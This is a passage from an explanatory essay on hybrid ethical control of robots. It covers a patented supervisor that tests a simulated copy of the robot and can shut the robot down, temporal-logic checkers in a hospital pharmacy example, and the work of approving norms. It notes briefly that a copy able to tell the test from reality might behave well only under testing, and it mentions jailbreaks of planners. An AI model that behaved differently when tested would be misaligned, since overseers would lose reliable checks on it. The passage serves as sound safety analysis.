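Scheutz and Arnold have also proposed a check that needs no access to a system's inner workings. Their patent, *Systems and methods for ensuring safe, norm-conforming and ethical behavior*, dates from 2 January 2024, but they filed it in 2018, before language models were good enough to guide robots. A supervising program copies the robot's software, including whatever it has learned, while the robot keeps working. It puts the copy into a simulation built from the robot's current sensor readings and presents it with an ethically difficult situation. If the copy behaves unacceptably, the supervising program takes control of the robot and either shuts it down safely or restores an earlier version of the software that passed the test.

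The supervising program runs beneath the robot's own software, so the robot cannot detect the test or prevent the shutdown. One version in the patent tests a single command by having the copy carry it out in simulation, and the real robot may proceed only if the result is acceptable. In the pharmacy, the copy would hand over the second dose only in simulation, so the patient would never receive it.

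The test would work for a language model as well as for any other system because it considers only behaviour. The norms are still explicit, but developers put them in the test by specifying which outcomes are acceptable. Arnold and Scheutz explain the reasoning behind the design in *The “big red button” is too late*, arguing that an emergency stop often comes after the harm and that a system should be tested throughout its working life. They also call their method less ideal than verifying a system whose ethical principles are explicit.

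The method has two demanding requirements. The simulation must be realistic enough that the copy cannot tell it from the real world, or the copy might behave well only during tests. Someone must also think of a suitable test, and a developer who never considered repeated doses would write neither a norm against them nor a test for them. The patent describes a design but includes no results.

### The repeated dose in a hybrid

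An invented hybrid for the pharmacy can combine several of these designs. Before the robot starts work, the head pharmacist writes that it must never give a patient a dose that the record shows as given. A language model translates the sentence into the ban on repeated doses in temporal logic. Someone trained in logic confirms the formula, and the hospital stores it. A request then passes through these stages:

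1. **Understanding (model).** The pharmacist says, "Could you do Mr Hill's tablets again?" A language model turns this into want(pharmacist, did(self, dispense(m))). An older parser might well have failed on "do".
2. **Authority (explicit).** DIARC checks its stored roles and finds that a pharmacist may ask for medicines.
3. **Planning (model).** The model proposes to open the drawer, take out the box and hand it over.
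4. **Perception (model and database).** The robot looks up the patient's record and adds the fact received(m).
5. **Enforcement (explicit).** The checker goes through the plan, finds that handing over the box would break the ban, and blocks the plan before the drawer opens.
6. **Replanning (model).** The planner receives the reason and proposes to ask the pharmacist about the entry. The checker finds nothing wrong with that.
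7. **Reply (both).** The model words the question, but the reason in it comes from the checker.

Suppose that the record lists the tablets under a brand name, while the pharmacist's request uses the generic name. The robot fails to match the two names, so it never adds received(m) at the fourth stage. The patient gets a second dose even though the ban is in the system, the formula is correct, and the checker works.

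### How much the guarantee covers

The checker catches a violation only if the norm is stored, the formula says what the norm means, and the robot perceives the relevant facts correctly. Suppose the chances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, and that they are independent. These figures are invented. The chance of catching a violation is then:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.7695

So the system catches about 77 per cent of attempted violations, although its logic never fails. The formula gives the safety chip's perfect score when all three chances are 1, as the experiment roughly arranged. If the hospital raised only the first figure, from 0.9 to 0.99, the system would catch about 85 per cent. With all three at 0.99, it would catch 97 per cent.

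Assuming that the failures are independent affects the total less than one might expect. The system would catch 75 per cent if the three kinds of failure never occurred in the same case, and 90 per cent if they overlapped as much as possible.

Another, more serious kind of dependence arises when the planner and the checker rely on the same reading of the patient's record. If the planner tried to dispense a repeated dose in 4 of every 100 requests that gave it the chance, and the checker missed 23 per cent of those attempts, about one patient in 100 would receive a second dose, provided that their mistakes were independent. With a shared reading, however, the planner will tend to propose a second dose exactly when the checker has no fact that would stop it. A hybrid is therefore safer if the checker gets its facts from a separate source, such as the pharmacy's database or a barcode on the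 box.

### Errors in translation and the burden of approval

The critics and the designers of hybrids have not argued this out in print, so the exchange here is a reconstruction from their work. A critic could say that a hybrid still lets a language model's errors in, and then gives them the appearance of logic. Consider the hospital rule "Don't give a second dose until the doctor has agreed." A natural translation is:

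¬second_dose until doctor_agreed

In temporal logic, this condition lapses permanently after the doctor agrees once. If the doctor approves a second dose on Monday, the formula also allows one on Tuesday and every day after that. The safety chip correctly uses the same pattern for a rule against picking up a pie before putting some fish in the fridge. Someone without much training in logic would probably approve both formulas, and the hybrid would then consistently enforce the wrong norm for doses.

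A defender can answer that this error is in a single formula, so anyone who finds it can correct it for every robot that uses the formula, whereas a model's misjudgement may depend on who tells the story or what else is in the room. People can also test a formula before approving it. A short list of invented cases, including one in which a single approval is followed by two further doses, would expose this mistake. Yang and colleagues also cite research in which even experts found it easier to verify a formula than to write one.

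Human approval works well for one formula, but much less well for thousands. The rule "you can visit hallway at most three times" becomes a formula that mentions the hallway 13 times. Generated robot constitutions are already as long as a short novel. If a model proposed 5,000 norms for a hospital and a person spent two minutes on each, approval would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Those norms would also form about 12.5 million pairs, any of which might conflict, and nobody could check that many by hand.

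To reduce the work of approving norms, hospitals could share an approved list. People would have to approve each norm once, not every decision the robot makes. A hybrid could also let unapproved norms make the robot more cautious but never let them lift a ban, though a robot with thousands of such norms might do very little. A defeasible logic, in which a general rule can give way to an exception, would help too. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) uses such a logic in its Normative Supervisor, a program that restricts a learning agent to behaviour its norms allow. With this logic, a hospital could approve a short rule against repeated doses and add the case of the vomited tablet later, without rewriting the rule.

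The critics of hybrids are right that it is still impractical for people to approve every norm of everyday life, but people can approve a few dozen norms whose violation could seriously hurt someone. It is sensible to leave greetings, table manners and most judgements about mugs to the model, and to keep explicit norms for jobs in which a mistake has serious consequences or somebody has to answer for it.

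### The jobs that explicit norms still do

Fixed prohibitions have the strongest experimental support. The safety chip enforced ten rules at once, and RoboGuard stopped nearly all unsafe plans even when the prompts were designed to cause harm. Both results depend on correct facts about the scene, but users' attempts at persuasion did not change what the checker allowed.

Most of these hybrids cannot rank conflicting norms. The safety chip joins all its rules with "and", so if two conflict it can only stop. RoboGuard puts safety above the user's wishes and has no further levels. Neither could weigh an unmet request against a repeated dose. The weighted planning in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* can make that kind of comparison, and language models do noticeably worse when a norm competes with a goal. But the evidence for the explicit method comes from a simulated vacuum cleaner.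 Its main advantage so far is that people can read and change the priorities. Nobody has shown that it makes better choices than a good model in a real hospital.

Authority also belongs in an explicit list. Scheutz told Tufts Now that the people who control his laboratory's robots have different levels of access, and that only a trusted person can tell a robot new facts and have it believe them. Scheutz and colleagues say that authority also depends on the situation. A traffic guard has the authority to make a robot wait at a crossing, but a shopping robot need not obey a stranger who asks it to walk them to their car. If the same stranger says that an aisle is blocked, though, the robot should take another one. A language model could help judge whether such advice is sensible, while the list determines whose orders the robot follows.

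Scheutz says that this access control "cannot be circumvented". That is plausible for the list itself, since a clever argument will not add a name to it. But the robot also has to recognise who is speaking, and somebody with a recording of the pharmacist's voice might get past that step. The evidence consists of demonstrations and successful jailbreaks of planners without this protection.

Explicit norms also let a robot trace its refusals to specific norms. In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) combined DIARC with place recognition and a norm-aware planner, so that the robot could detect norm violations in its own plans and refuse to carry out those plans. DIARC can trace practical obstacles in the same way, down to the exact step the robot is missing. In a demonstration by Scheutz and colleagues,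 a person teaches a robot that a squat consists of raising its arms, crouching, standing up and lowering its arms. When the person asks for a squat, the robot goes through the steps and replies that it doesn't know how to crouch.

People also want a robot to cite the norm when it refuses, as Hanson and colleagues found, and the method of Kasenberg and colleagues can supply the norm that determined the choice. A hybrid can lose this advantage. In the safety chip, the automaton finds the violation but GPT-4 writes the explanation, which could describe the violation wrongly. A safer design would have the checker supply the norm and the facts and let the model choose only the wording.

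A hybrid could perhaps improve most on both language models and explicit norm systems in how it lets users correct a robot. Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, describe robots that learn a new rule or norm from a single instruction. But the demonstrations used sentences that the robot's language system could handle, and a nurse in a hurry will not stick to those. A language model could turn the nurse's complaint into a proposed norm, read it back in plain English with an example of what it would forbid, and store it only if the nurse agreed and had the authority to change it. Yang and colleagues list a similar idea as future work, a dialogue through which people with no training in logic could set a robot's rules and confirm that the robot had interpreted them correctly.
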